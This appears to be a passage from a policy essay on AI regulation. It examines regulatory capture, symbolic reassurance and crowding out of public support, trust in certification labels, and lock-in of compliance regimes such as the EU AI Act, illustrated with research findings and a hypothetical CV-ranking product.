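Nobody has shown that the FRONTIER Act is a product of capture. It would tighten federal rules, and OpenAI announced its support almost eight weeks after the sponsors published the text. Earlier private lobbying may have shaped the draft, and evidence of it would change this assessment. Even then, capture would probably be weak, because federal law would demand less of these developers without the Act. The strongest reason to suspect capture is the clause that would stop states from adding their own requirements in this field.

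The antitrust request shows intent and action more clearly than any other case, but it did not change policy because the administration and leading senators rejected it. A narrow exemption for sharing safety tests might serve the public well. A broad exemption would be different if it let the largest developers decide together how fast to develop AI, and no official could set the terms or end the agreement. If Congress granted such an exemption, the remaining dispute would be over how much the slowdown had reduced the risk.

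## Does visible compliance make the public less likely to resist?

The AI companies' request for an antitrust exemption ran into trouble because senators, officials and campaign groups were watching. Few people watch standards committees, and critics of compliance regimes expect the public to watch even less once products carry a mark suggesting someone has checked them. Political scientists made this argument about other regulated industries long before anyone applied it to AI.

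### Three accounts of a quiet public

In *Symbols and Political Quiescence*, Murray Edelman (1960) studied when people stop protesting about the regulation of business. He objected to the common explanation that some groups win in politics because their opponents are apathetic. He focused instead on quiescence, the absence of protest, because it can be observed, unlike apathy, which is a state of mind.

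Some groups want resources, such as money or the freedom to act as they please, while others want a sign that somebody is dealing with a threat. A few large firms with a lot at stake know what they want from a regulator, track its decisions and sue when they lose. Consumers are many and scattered, and most learn only that a law has passed and an agency exists. They feel protected and stop pressing for action, so the agency can decide one case after another in the firms' favour without much protest. This can happen without anyone planning it, and the legislators who passed the law may sincerely believe in it.

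The article became a chapter of Edelman's book *The Symbolic Uses of Politics* (1964), and his readers still use the term "symbolic reassurance". Econlib's *A Must Read* (2010) applied it to Elizabeth Warren, who was then setting up a federal agency to protect borrowers. The agency later won about $20 billion in refunds, cancelled debts and other relief for consumers, so it is easy to call a regulator symbolic too early.

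In *The Language of Participation and the Language of Resistance* (1975), Edelman added that people of low status fall quiet when others describe their dealings with the authorities as joint participation in policy. This raises a concern about JTC 21, the committee drafting the AI Act's standards, where unions and consumer groups have seats. Their presence may improve the standards, but it may also reassure outsiders when it changes nothing.

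The legal sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how companies responded to the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, which banned discrimination at work. The ban is broad and ambiguous, so managers had to decide what it meant in practice. According to a summary of her book *Working Law*, virtually all companies now have anti-discrimination policies, yet women and minorities remain underrepresented, especially in senior jobs. Edelman considers diversity programmes "little more than cosmetic compliance", a phrase quoted in Hetzler's review of the book. Courts nevertheless came to defer to the mere presence of these programmes, so the firms that the law was meant to restrain ended up defining what it required.

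Kimberly Krawiec, a law professor, named three conditions for this outcome in her comment on *Working Law* (2016): ambiguous law, no clear measures of outcomes, and intermediaries who interpret the law for firms. The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems meet all three, because the requirements are general, the standards tend to prescribe processes, and consultants already sell advice on both. But American judges came to defer gradually, whereas European legislators chose deference openly when they created the presumption of conformity. They also let the European Commission reject a standard before the presumption applies.

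Two 2019 papers also question how far Lauren Edelman's theory applies. *Political Economy and Working Law* argues that managers do not always harm employees when they reshape the law, and *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* asks when symbolic structures might be effective. A complaints office set up for appearances can still employ someone who takes complaints seriously.

The third account is more favorable to governments. *The Public as Thermostat* (Christopher Wlezien, 1995) proposes that people compare the policy they have with the policy they want. If P* is the level the public wants, P the actual level and R the demand for more, then R = P* − P. A change in demand is therefore the change in what people want minus the change in policy. Suppose the public wants regulation at 60 on a scale from 0 to 100 and has 30, so demand for more is 30. A law that raises regulation to 50 cuts that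 demand to 10, even though people still want 60.

Wlezien tested this on American budgets, using yearly surveys from 1973 to 1991 that asked whether the government spent too little, too much or about the right amount on defence and five social areas, including health and education. Support for further increases fell when Congress approved more money and rose when it approved less.

All three accounts can explain why protest fades after a new law, but they differ about what happens in other situations:

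| Situation | Murray Edelman | Lauren Edelman | Thermostat |
|---|---|---|---|
| A law passes but changes little | Demand for more falls anyway | Courts and officials accept firms' programmes as compliance | Demand barely moves if people can see how little changed |
| A law gives real protection | Demand falls | Depends on whether anyone measures outcomes | Demand falls as protection rises |
| The government later weakens the law quietly | The public stays calm while the law's name and marks survive | Firms' programmes continue and still satisfy the courts | Demand rises again if people notice |

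Lauren Edelman's theory is mainly about judges and officials. Under it, the public might go on complaining and still lose.

The thermostatic response depends on people noticing policy. Wlezien expected it to work where policy is clearly defined and salient to the public, and Pacheco (2013), in *The thermostatic model of responsiveness in the American States*, found that responses in the states depended on how salient an issue was. In the Niskanen Center's *How Does the Public Move Right When Policy Moves Left?* (2022), Wlezien and Stuart Soroka describe how people learn from television and newspapers which way national policy is heading.

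Atkinson, Coggins and colleagues, in *The Dynamics of Public Opinion*, think people need even less information than that. Most Americans know which party holds the White House and roughly what it stands for, and they infer the direction of policy from those two facts. The shortcut fails on issues where the parties do not regularly take opposite sides.

AI regulation does not yet divide US politicians clearly by party. The FRONTIER Act, the House bill on the most capable models, has sponsors from both parties, while two Republican senators, Ted Cruz and Josh Hawley, disagree about how much AI law the country needs. Conformity assessment is also much harder for the public to follow than a defence budget. If the European Commission accepted a weak standard on bias testing, hardly any job applicants would know that their protection had slipped. Murray Edelman's theory that symbolic policies can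 reassure the public fits that situation better than the thermostat model, in which the public notices policy changes and adjusts its demands.

### Experiments on reforms that weaken support for law

Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, ran experiments on voters, environmental activists and government officials to test whether companies can prevent a strict law by making a modest voluntary reform. As Malhotra (2019) explains, participants first rated their support for a strict measure, such as a ban on plastic packaging for food and drink, then rated it again after learning that companies might regulate themselves. The researchers varied how much the companies promised (30% or 70% recycled content) and how many took part (half the industry or all of it).

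Support for strict law fell in all three groups. In simulations, supporters of regulation dominated in 68% of cases when companies did nothing. That fell to 4% when the whole industry made the stronger promise, and to 16% when it made the weaker one. The number of companies taking part mattered more than how much they promised. The simulations turn shifts in opinion into wins and losses, so these percentages do not measure how many participants changed their minds.

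The finding about participation matters for AI because a law requires the whole industry to take part. Except for older products exempted by grandfathering, every high-risk AI system sold in the EU will have to carry the CE mark, however demanding the checks behind it are. A voluntary code should reassure people less if a large company refuses to sign, as Meta did with the EU's code for general-purpose models. But participants in the experiments were choosing between voluntary effort and law, so the experiments did not test whether people who already have one law lose interest in a stricter one.

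A set of six experiments published in 2019 looked at a similar effect in climate policy. Participants decided whether they would introduce a carbon tax. Some of them could also choose a nudge, a measure that steers people without forcing them, which in this case signed households up to green electricity unless they opted out. Support for the tax usually fell when the nudge was on offer or came first:

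| Comparison | People compared | Support for tax without the nudge | Support for tax with the nudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 201 | 70% | 55% |
| Repeat of the first | 401 | 72% | 63% |
| Tax described as raising everyday costs | 399 | 46% | 38% |
| Costly tax again, green nudge | about 400 | 45% | 26% |
| Costly tax, unrelated pension nudge | about 400 | 44% | 44% |
| Nudge question before the tax question | 409 | 61% | 43% |
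| Same test on alumni of a public policy school | 321 | 76% | 59% |
| Repeat of the order test | 379 | 70% | 60% |

Three of the smaller drops could individually have been due to chance. Pooled together, the environmental experiments showed a modest but clear effect of 0.30 standard deviations (95% interval 0.22 to 0.37). The alumni were no more resistant than other people, though more than half had held jobs in which they influenced policy.

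The pension nudge did not change support for the carbon tax, so people had not just tired of choosing policies. They accepted the cheaper measure in place of the expensive one when both addressed the same problem. By that logic, a CE mark on a CV ranker could weaken demand for stricter rules on hiring software without affecting demand for controls on the most capable models. That assumes people keep the two issues apart, and many may think of both as "AI".

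The last experiment also tested two messages meant to undo the effect. Support for the tax was 60% among participants told nothing more, 72% among those told how little the nudge would reduce total emissions, and 73% among those told that the tax revenue could reduce other taxes. Neither message made the nudge significantly less popular. If this carries over to AI, a government could keep its compliance regime and avoid much of the false reassurance by explaining that, for most sensitive uses, the CE mark means the maker checked its own product.

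Seth Werfel found a related effect of people's own efforts. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, Japan ran a national campaign to save electricity. Werfel surveyed about 12,000 people there on whether they supported a higher carbon tax (Kubota 2017, *Emphasizing individual solutions to big issues can reduce support for government efforts*). Half of them also checked off ways they had saved energy, and this half was about 13% less likely to support the tax. The two groups had presumably saved about the same amount of electricity, so the difference came from being reminded of it.

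Werfel then sent the checklist to about 200 people who had first answered without it. Those who ticked the most boxes turned against government action the most. A checklist with only one very easy task had no effect, which suggests that people need to feel they have made real progress. He also tested whether feeling morally good about oneself explained the result, but the test was inconclusive. Kaitlin Raimi, a researcher at the University of Michigan, judged the effects small but big enough to sway a close election, according to climatechange.ie's *Why environmentally friendly behavior can reduce support for environmentally friendly policy*.

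Companies do most of the work of complying with AI rules, so Werfel's result applies less directly than Malhotra's. Werfel's may still apply to employers. A personnel manager who has read the instructions for Shortlist, the hypothetical CV ranker, and filled in a form on human oversight might well feel that the firm has done enough about biased hiring.

### Studies that found no such effect

Other researchers have looked for this crowding out and did not find it. *Exposure to individual climate solutions does not reduce support for systemic solutions* (Ghasemi, Almasi and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments. In the first, 303 Iranians and 308 Australian students rated ten climate measures. Some saw mostly changes in personal behaviour, others mostly government policies, and others an equal mix. In the second, about 625 Australians saw only personal measures, only government policies,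 or a science quiz. Whatever they had seen, participants still supported government policy, held the government more responsible than individuals and saw little conflict between the two approaches.

The first experiment had roughly 100 people per group, which gave it only a little better than even odds of detecting an effect of 0.30 standard deviations in either country. The second had about 200 per group and would probably have detected an effect of that size, so the null result is informative, at least for Australia.

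Differences in study design may explain the disagreement. In the carbon tax experiments, participants saw a costly policy beside a painless one. Ghasemi's participants mostly rated measures on a list and were not invited to swap one for another. Sparkman, Attari and Weber also found in *Moderating spillover* that reflecting on one's own green habits rarely weakens support for climate policy. When it did, the policy's costs fell on individuals, not industry. By contrast, Landcare Research's *Crowding out* surveyed 1,846 owners of small rural properties in New Zealand and found that those who first read about the importance of individual action were less willing to support climate policy than those who had not.

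The point about costs could matter a great deal for AI, because developers would be the first to pay for stricter rules. If people accept substitutes only to avoid paying more themselves, visible compliance should do little to weaken demand for such rules. But companies would also be the first to pay for a ban on plastic packaging, and support for that ban dropped in Malhotra's experiments.

The evidence supports a limited version of the critics' claim. A modest measure can weaken support for a stronger one if people see it as dealing with the same problem, and accurate information can prevent much of the loss. Nearly all these experiments recorded opinions within minutes of the prompt, and none tested whether the effect lasts for years, through scandals and elections, as lock-in would require. Raimi (2021), in *How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support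 for climate policies*, advises campaigners to present small actions as steps towards a larger goal. Officials could present a conformity assessment the same way.

### Do labels make people trust AI?

For *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), Scharowski, Benk and colleagues interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 about a label that an independent body would award to AI systems after an audit. The label raised people's trust in AI and their willingness to use it, particularly when the stakes were high. The AI Act regulates high-stakes uses most heavily, so a label could raise trust most where a mistake does the most damage.

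*Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a University of Melbourne and KPMG survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, points to the same conclusion. About four in five respondents said they would trust an AI system more if it came with assurances such as monitoring for accuracy or compliance with international standards. People tend to overstate how much a feature would influence them when a survey names it, so the true share is probably lower.

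Neither study distinguishes deserved from undeserved trust. An honest label and an unsupported one would raise trust equally, because respondents know only what is on the label. The CE mark is also a weaker signal than the label in the experiment. Consumers have seen it on chargers and toys for decades, usually without knowing what it means, and most AI systems that carry it will not have been independently audited.

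Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, of the Oxford Internet Institute, argue in *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence and the European Union AI Act* (2024) that the AI Act invites this confusion because the EU treats AI as trustworthy when its risks are acceptable. The maker or an assessor makes a yes-or-no judgement about whether a risk is acceptable before a sale, whereas trust is a matter of degree and is up to the person affected by the AI, who may have good reasons to withhold it.

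Suppose Shortlist wrongly rejects 4% of good applicants, and its maker judges that acceptable because tired recruiters do worse. The product can pass its conformity assessment. An applicant already rejected by three companies that use it may still distrust it, and the assessment doesn't show that she is wrong. Nobody asked her whether 4% was acceptable, although the errors harm applicants like her.

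Laux and his co-authors reviewed research on trust in public institutions and in public-sector AI. They concluded that the EU had adopted too simple an idea of trust, and that it was uncertain whether the Act would raise citizens' trust at all. They also warned that people's trust might not match how trustworthy the systems are. People who ignore the mark may refuse useful products, and people who believe it too readily may stop asking for better ones.

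### Opinion before and after the laws

The main surveys do not show that the arrival of AI laws has calmed people. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023, and was 51% in 2024 and 50% in June 2025. In a Gallup poll in spring 2025, 80% of Americans wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if that slowed development. In an August 2024 Pew survey, 58% worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, and 21% that it would go too far.

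The Melbourne and KPMG survey ran from November 2024 to January 2025, a few months after the AI Act became law. In the 17 countries with earlier figures, five of them in the EU, the share of people worried about AI had risen from 49% in 2022 to 62%. Pew found in spring 2025 that a median of 53% of adults across 25 countries trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively, more than trusted the United States or China. Symbolic reassurance depends on this kind of confidence, but a single survey doesn't show whether the Act created it.

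These figures rule out only a dramatic calming effect by mid-2025. ChatGPT reached the public in November 2022, and American concern jumped within a year. The AI Act might have lowered concern by several points while new products raised it by more, and the survey would record only the net result. We also can't observe how concerned the same Europeans would have been without the Act. Most of the symbols that should reassure people were still missing. The Act's high-risk rules do not apply until December 2027, so an applicant could not yet have seen a CE mark based on them.

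The American state laws are even harder to test. California's SB 53 became law in September 2025, after these surveys. A national poll of 5,000 people includes about 600 Californians, so chance could explain a shift of less than about six points in Californian opinion between two such polls. A convincing study would ask large samples in several states the same questions before and after some of those states passed a law.

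People answer "Should there be more regulation of AI?" by comparing current regulation with what they want, so a fall in support fits both the thermostat model and Murray Edelman's theory of symbolic reassurance. A better survey would also ask how much protection people want and what they think the law already does. If people wanted as much protection as before and understood the law correctly, the thermostat model would explain the fall. If they wrongly believed that officials tested every CV ranker, symbolic reassurance would be the better explanation.

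During 2026, organised groups became more vocal, including the AI employees who signed the slowdown petition and the campaigners who wrote to the Senate. This fits Murray Edelman's theory that organised groups follow the details and are the hardest to satisfy with symbolic measures. Their activity is weak evidence about the wider public. But Malhotra's results complicate Edelman's theory, because environmental activists also became somewhat less supportive of strict law when an industry offered a modest reform.

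The EU's postponement of the AI Act's high-risk rules in July 2026 gives researchers a cleaner test. People did not get the protection they had reason to expect in August, but the Act stayed in force and kept its name and most of its publicity. The thermostat model predicts that Europeans who noticed the delay wanted more regulation afterwards, while Murray Edelman's model predicts that most people still felt protected.

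### When a calm public is right

Less public resistance is not a problem if the products have become safer. People stopped campaigning for many safety rules because they won them, and a public that kept demanding more regulation no matter what it received would be a poor guide for government. The critics' argument is about people who are calm only because they don't know the facts.

Compliance records alone don't show whether harm has fallen. In Gujarat, private auditors reported many polluting plants as compliant, so a resident who relied on their reports would have been reassured without good reason. To test hiring software, researchers could send matched applications that differ only in the applicant's age or name, and compare rejection rates before and after the rules take effect. This would cost far more than counting certificates, but the number of certificates could rise every year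 without any change in rejection rates.

The other question is whether people would stay unconcerned if they had accurate information. Researchers could show job applicants Shortlist's CE mark, tell half of them that the firm had assessed its own product, and then ask everyone whether an outside body should check such systems. If the informed half wanted outside checks much more often, the mark had been reassuring people about something it does not guarantee. If both halves gave similar answers, applicants either already understood the mark or were content with self-assessment, and a government would have less reason to think their silence came from a misunderstanding.

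## Why might a regime become hard to change once it is running?

Suppose job applicants learned that the maker of Shortlist, the hypothetical CV ranker, had checked its own product, and most then wanted an outside check. Firms that had trained staff and written procedures for self-assessment would still have reasons to resist. In the 1980s economists began to study lock-in, in which people stay with an arrangement after a better one becomes available. Most of their examples were machines. Lock-in can result when a process is path-dependent, meaning that its outcome depends on earlier events, some of which may be accidents.

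### Why an early lead can last

Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, modelled people choosing between technologies that improve as more people adopt them, a pattern known as increasing returns. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, who dispute his conclusions, reproduced an example from the paper in *Path Dependence* (1998). Part of it shows what a person gains from each of two technologies:

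| Previous adopters | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology A | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 20 |
| Technology B | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 16 | 19 | 34 |

The first person picks A, which makes A slightly better for the second person, who also picks it, and so on. If a hundred people choose this way, they would have done better by all picking B, but nobody had a reason to pick it first. In Arthur's wider model, chance events decide which technology gets the early lead, and ordinary taxes or subsidies cannot easily undo the result.

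Arthur identified four conditions that produce increasing returns, and *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (Pierson, 2000) applies them to public policy. Compliance regimes plausibly meet all four. Setting up a quality management system is expensive, and staff get better at running it with practice. Employers and inspectors can more easily compare suppliers that follow the same standard. A firm choosing between standards has reason to pick the one it expects others to pick.

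The best-known story of lock-in comes from *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985). Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, rearranged the keys on his early typewriter to stop the type bars from jamming, and Remington agreed to manufacture it in 1873. At the start of the 1880s, the United States had little more than 5,000 such keyboards, and rivals were designing machines that did not jam. Then touch typing appeared, which suited Remington's layout. Typists learned the layout that most offices had, which led offices to buy more machines with that layout. By the mid-1890s, the engineering reason for QWERTY was disappearing, just as the industry settled on it.

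Typewriter manufacturers adapted to typists because rearranging keys was cheaper than retraining. Similarly, legislators can easily rewrite an article of the AI Act, but the people who have learned to work under the old article have to retrain. *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?* (David, 1994) compares an organisation's codes and channels of information to durable equipment. By that comparison, Shortlist's written procedures are equipment that a new rule can make obsolete.

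Even users who would all prefer a new standard may wait for one another to switch. *Installed Base and Compatibility* (Farrell and Saloner, 1986) showed that when a switch has to be gradual, the first to move bear more than their share of the burden of being incompatible with everyone else. Farrell and Saloner had found in 1985 that identical firms with full information would not get stuck this way, but that firms unsure of each other's preferences might. The 1986 paper also describes the opposite danger, that newcomers adopt a new standard too readily because they ignore the harm to people left behind on the old one. Companies that bought ISO/IEC 42001 certificates were in a similar position when the European Commission rejected that standard as a basis for the presumption of conformity.

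A government can end the waiting by setting a date for everyone to switch. Pierson gives the example of Britain's change to metric units, which scattered buyers and sellers would have struggled to organise themselves. He adds that this was a modest case, since the main difficulty was getting everyone to switch at once and the cost of switching was low.

### Why staying put may be right

In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Liebowitz and Margolis found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was worse than its main rival, the layout August Dvorak patented in the 1930s. David had cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which retraining typists on Dvorak's keyboard repaid its cost within ten days. Liebowitz and Margolis found that Dvorak, then a lieutenant commander, had supervised the study, which they called "transparently rigged" in his favour. They traced most other claims for his keyboard to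 his own writings. Several studies by others found little or no advantage. QWERTY, the standard example of lock-in, may therefore show only that people kept a keyboard about as good as the alternative.

They also re-examined the contest between the videotape formats Betamax and VHS, which the better format had supposedly lost. Tests by the magazine *Consumer Reports* found no consistent difference in picture quality. Sony's Betamax reached the market about two years before VHS, so increasing returns should have favoured it. But VHS tapes ran longer, which suited users better, and by mid-1979 VHS was outselling Betamax by more than two to one in the United States.

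The theoretical part of their reply is in Liebowitz and Margolis's *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, which separates three degrees of path dependence:

| Degree | What happened | Was it a mistake? |
|---|---|---|
| First | An early choice lasts, and it was as good as any other | No |
| Second | The choice was the best one on the information available, but later looks worse and is costly to change | People may regret it, but they could not have known better |
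| Third | People knew of a better option that was worth its cost, and failed to take it | Yes |

Only third-degree path dependence involves a bad outcome that people could have corrected. Liebowitz and Margolis think writers on lock-in often prove only first- or second-degree path dependence, which nobody disputes, and then draw conclusions that require the third.

Real switching costs can justify keeping an inferior arrangement. Suppose a factory's old machine costs €8 per item to run, while a new one would cost €6 per item to run plus €3 per item to buy. Someone starting from nothing might well buy the new machine, but the factory is right to keep the old one until it wears out, because €8 is less than €9. Similarly, if a regime is slightly worse than an alternative but switching would require a thousand firms to retrain their staff, keeping it may be the better policy.

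Liebowitz and Margolis also doubt that third-degree cases are common in markets, because anyone who sees the better option can make money from it. By Arthur's figures, a hundred people adopting one after another would gain 1,750 in total from B and 1,450 from A, so a company that owned B could afford to pay early adopters more than A's owner could. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) describes laboratory experiments by Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan, who found no cases of participants staying with an inferior product and concluded that the danger lay "more in the minds of theorists" than in real markets.

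For AI policy, this reply changes what critics have to prove. A legislature that knew little about AI in 2024 did not necessarily make a mistake if the regime it chose looks poor in 2030, and keeping that regime is not a mistake if the burden of changing it would outweigh the benefits. But the legislators of 2024 could foresee that they would learn more. If they knew that an available design was equally good and easier to change, rejecting it would be a third-degree error.

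### Why politics may correct itself more slowly

Pierson accepts that markets sometimes escape bad paths, but thinks the mechanisms that let them do so are much weaker in politics. A company that invents a better videotape can patent it and raise money on its expected sales, but nobody can patent a better AI Act. A public body also rarely faces a competitor ready to take its customers, and officials find it hard to tell whether a policy has failed and which part caused the failure.

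Politicians also have short time horizons. Pierson quotes David Stockman, President Reagan's budget director, who in 1981 refused to spend "a lot of political capital on some other guy's problem" that would not arise until 2010. Firms pay for a new AI regime in the first year or two, while the benefit may arrive after the responsible minister has left office. Legislators sometimes make rules hard to change on purpose, to bind rivals who may win the next election or to convince others that they will keep a promise. A developer deciding whether to build a compliance department may reasonably want such a promise, so some resistance to change helps a regime work.

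Liebowitz and Margolis partly agree. In their 1998 article, they write that they are "less sanguine" about avoiding path dependence where law grows out of earlier law, because such law has fewer ways of making large jumps. But they cite one encouraging piece of evidence from American state laws on limited liability companies. The provisions of these laws became more uniform, but the earliest version of a provision was not especially likely to become the standard.

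Pierson's argument gives reasons to expect slow correction but doesn't measure how slow it would be. It also doesn't show why firms resist change, since a firm may oppose a better rule to avoid a real cost or to keep rivals out.

### A model of who opposes a better rule

This example uses invented numbers to separate those two motives. Several certified firms sell CV rankers under rule A and share profits of €6 million a year equally. The government is considering rule B, which protects applicants better and would save each certified firm €40,000 a year in paperwork, or €200,000 over five years. Each firm would have to pay a one-off sum to adopt rule B. Rule B would also be easy enough to meet that two new firms could enter the market and split the same profits equally with the existing firms.

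A firm opposes B if the cost of adopting it, plus the profit lost to the entrants, is more than the saving. With *n* certified firms, each one's yearly profit falls from 6/*n* to 6/(*n* + 2) million euros, so over five years each loses 60/(*n*(*n* + 2)) million euros. The results depend on how many firms are already certified and on whether adoption costs €100,000 or €300,000:

| Certified firms | Profit each loses to entrants | Net result per firm if B costs €100,000 | Net result per firm if B costs €300,000 | Net result for all certified firms if B costs €300,000 |
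|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | €1,714,000 | −€1,614,000 | −€1,814,000 | −€9.1 million |
| 10 | €500,000 | −€400,000 | −€600,000 | −€6.0 million |
| 20 | €136,000 | −€36,000 | −€236,000 | −€4.7 million |
| 50 | €23,000 | +€77,000 | −€123,000 | −€6.2 million |
| 100 | €6,000 | +€94,000 | −€106,000 | −€10.6 million |

If adopting B is cheap, firms oppose it when there are 23 or fewer of them and support it when there are 24 or more. They object only because two more firms would enter, and those entrants take less from each existing firm when more firms already share the market. A regime with a handful of certified firms can therefore be harder to change than one with dozens.

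If adopting B is expensive, every firm opposes it, however many firms there are. Each firm loses less as the number of firms grows, but their combined loss falls only until there are about 22 firms. It then rises because each newly certified firm adds its own cost of adopting B. If a government waits while the number of firms grows from 20 to 100, the combined loss more than doubles.

The calculation is different for society as a whole, because profit that moves from certified firms to entrants is not lost. Suppose B brings applicants and employers benefits worth €8 million over five years, after subtracting what the entrants spend to enter. The expensive version has a real cost of €100,000 per certified firm, after the saving on paperwork. With 20 firms, B is worth €6 million more than it costs. With 80 it breaks even, and with 100 it loses €2 million, so keeping A is the right decision.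 Liebowitz and Margolis describe this last situation, but a government that could have adopted B earlier has lost the benefit by waiting.

These sums leave out what firms originally spent on rule A because firms can't recover that money under either rule. A firm that spent €2 million on A should therefore make the same choice as one that spent €200,000. Pierson makes a related point when he calls "sunk costs" an unfortunate name for lock-in. People stay because their past investments still bring benefits and an alternative would need new ones.

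The opposition also depends on how easily firms can organise. With five firms, each has €1.8 million at stake and can hire its own lobbyist. With a hundred, each has only €106,000 at stake, which might not pay for much lobbying, so they need a trade association. Founding one takes effort, but associations can last a long time. Pierson cites work by the political scientist Theda Skocpol on 58 very large American voluntary associations. Of the 40 founded before 1900, 19 kept more than 1% of the population as members for at least fifty years. These figures cover only associations that grew very large, so they don't show that most associations last.

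Certified firms would welcome a new rule if it made entry harder and protected more of their profit than it cost them. With ten certified firms, a version of B that kept out two expected rivals would protect €500,000 of each firm's profit over five years, more than the €100,000 net cost of the expensive version. Whether firms resist a change therefore depends heavily on how it affects entry, which is separate from whether it makes the rules stricter.

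### Procedures, certificates and contracts

Spending on compliance makes some later changes easier. Once a developer has a quality management system, it can add another test to its procedures for much less than a firm that has none. Past spending does little to prevent a moderate tightening of the same system. It does hinder replacing the system, because a liability law, for example, would make much of the paperwork less useful. It barely hinders loosening the rules, since a firm can stop following a procedure without buying anything, although some firms would lose the protection from rivals that the rules give them.

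Firms have a natural opportunity to change their procedures when their certificates from notified bodies expire, but their contracts end on many different dates. Suppose an employer signs up for Shortlist in 2028 for three years, and its contract requires the maker to follow EN 18286, the European standard on quality management for AI. If the Commission withdraws that standard in 2029, the law changes in a day, but the maker must still follow the old procedures for that employer until 2031. It may also have to follow new ones for other customers.

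References to standards in contracts mostly make it harder to loosen or replace those standards. An employer may go on demanding a procedure after the law has dropped it, especially if its lawyers copy the clause from one contract to the next. Tightening is easier because a contract that sets a minimum does not stop the law from requiring more. Contracts are also subject to the waiting problem that Farrell and Saloner studied, because no legislature sets a common date for them to change, and a supplier that proposes a new standard first may appear to be avoiding the old one.

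### Auditors and advisers

A compliance regime also creates businesses that sell compliance services. Suppose an outside review of a quality management system took ten days at BSI's listed price of €2,390 a day. Dropping the requirement would save each client €23,900, while an assessor with a hundred clients would lose about €2.4 million in revenue. The assessor would therefore have much more reason to lobby for the requirement than any one client would have to lobby against it.

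American states are beginning to create a market for audits of the most capable models. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) reports that Illinois will soon require frontier developers to hire independent auditors, and that California will designate and oversee organisations that verify AI risks. It also describes a proposal from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for an industry body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers. OpenAI's Sam Altman praised the idea, while Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly told President Trump that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea. The industry body, like an auditing firm, would have staff whose jobs depended on the regime.

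Auditors and advisers have reason to resist loosening or replacing the rules, and to support stricter rules that require more outside checks. But stricter rules don't always benefit them. An auditor paid by developers would lose work if the government banned the product or if public inspectors took over the testing. Advisers who sell help with complicated rules gain little from a simple rule, however strict it is.

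The people best able to explain what is wrong with a regime would often lose income if it changed. But their influence on AI policy is still mostly a prediction, since the high-risk rules have not begun to apply.

### Products under the old rules

The grandfathering rules in Article 111 of the AI Act exempt most existing high-risk systems until their design changes significantly. Other parts of the Article only postpone the duties. For example, developers of general-purpose models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

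The exemption is valuable. By the 2021 cost estimate, a thirty-person firm that assesses its own product would spend roughly €390,000 to €460,000 on compliance over five years. An exempt rival of the same size could avoid much of that cost as long as it left its product's design largely unchanged. It might put off an improvement worth €200,000, even one that made its rankings fairer, because the change would end the exemption and expose it to the full cost of compliance.

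An exempt firm will oppose any attempt to end its exemption, so grandfathering makes it harder to tighten the rules for old products. The firm may welcome stricter rules for new products, which only its rivals have to follow. It also has a reason to oppose loosening those rules, because simpler rules for newcomers would reduce its advantage. An exemption can therefore win support for a reform and then create a group that defends both the reform and the exemption.

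Without an exemption for existing products, a new rule may face so much opposition that legislators abandon it, and customers may suddenly lose products they rely on. An exemption without an end date, such as the one for CV-ranking systems sold to private employers, is more likely to cause lock-in than one that expires. Makers of systems meant for public authorities know their deadline is 2030, so they can plan their next version around it.

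### Copies abroad

Other countries often borrow from European regulation. Brazil's 2018 data protection law resembles the EU's GDPR, and South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, sets special duties for "high-impact" AI. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the EU's influence on foreign laws and companies the "Brussels effect". Companies can also apply European rules in countries that haven't copied them, because making one version of a product may cost less than making several.

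When other countries copy a regime, they mainly weaken the case for loosening it. Suppose the EU and another country both require CV-ranking software to keep detailed logs, and the EU drops the rule. A company selling in both places still has to build the logs, so it saves little and has less reason to lobby for the change. Replacing the regime also becomes less attractive, because exporters would have to comply with two different systems. Tightening the EU's rules could make them differ from the copies too, but a company that already meets the shared rules would only have to add to its existing compliance work.

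The EU can amend the AI Act without any foreign government's permission, so this channel works through exporters' calculations and is probably weak at present. South Korea's law has its own definitions and duties, and following a European harmonised standard gives a firm no presumption of conformity with that law. The effect would grow if other countries began to accept European certificates or wrote European standards into their own laws. It would matter little to Shortlist's maker, which so far plans to sell only in Europe.

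### How many bodies must agree

To amend the AI Act, the Commission has to propose a change, and the European Parliament and a qualified majority of governments have to accept it. A qualified majority is at least 55% of member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. This is a lower barrier than the EU's unanimity rules, which Pierson cites as an example of a high barrier to change. In the United States, most bills need a majority in the House of Representatives, in practice 60 of the 100 senators, and the president's signature.

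Requiring several bodies to agree makes rules harder to tighten or loosen, and the existing rules stay in place when those bodies disagree. The AI Act's shortcut for changing its list of high-risk uses is less neutral. The Commission can add or remove uses by delegated act, but it may remove one only if the use no longer poses significant risks and its removal does not lower the overall level of protection. A government that wanted to loosen the rules only because they cost too much would have to go through the full legislative process.

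Executive decisions are much easier to reverse. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. Ramzanali and Lenhart report that the restrictions ended within weeks after informal negotiations. Auditors and certified firms had no time to build businesses around them. Ramzanali and Lenhart cite the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who consider this way of regulating less transparent, accountable and stable than ordinary law. Easy reversal becomes a drawback when companies and the public cannot tell what the rules will be next month.

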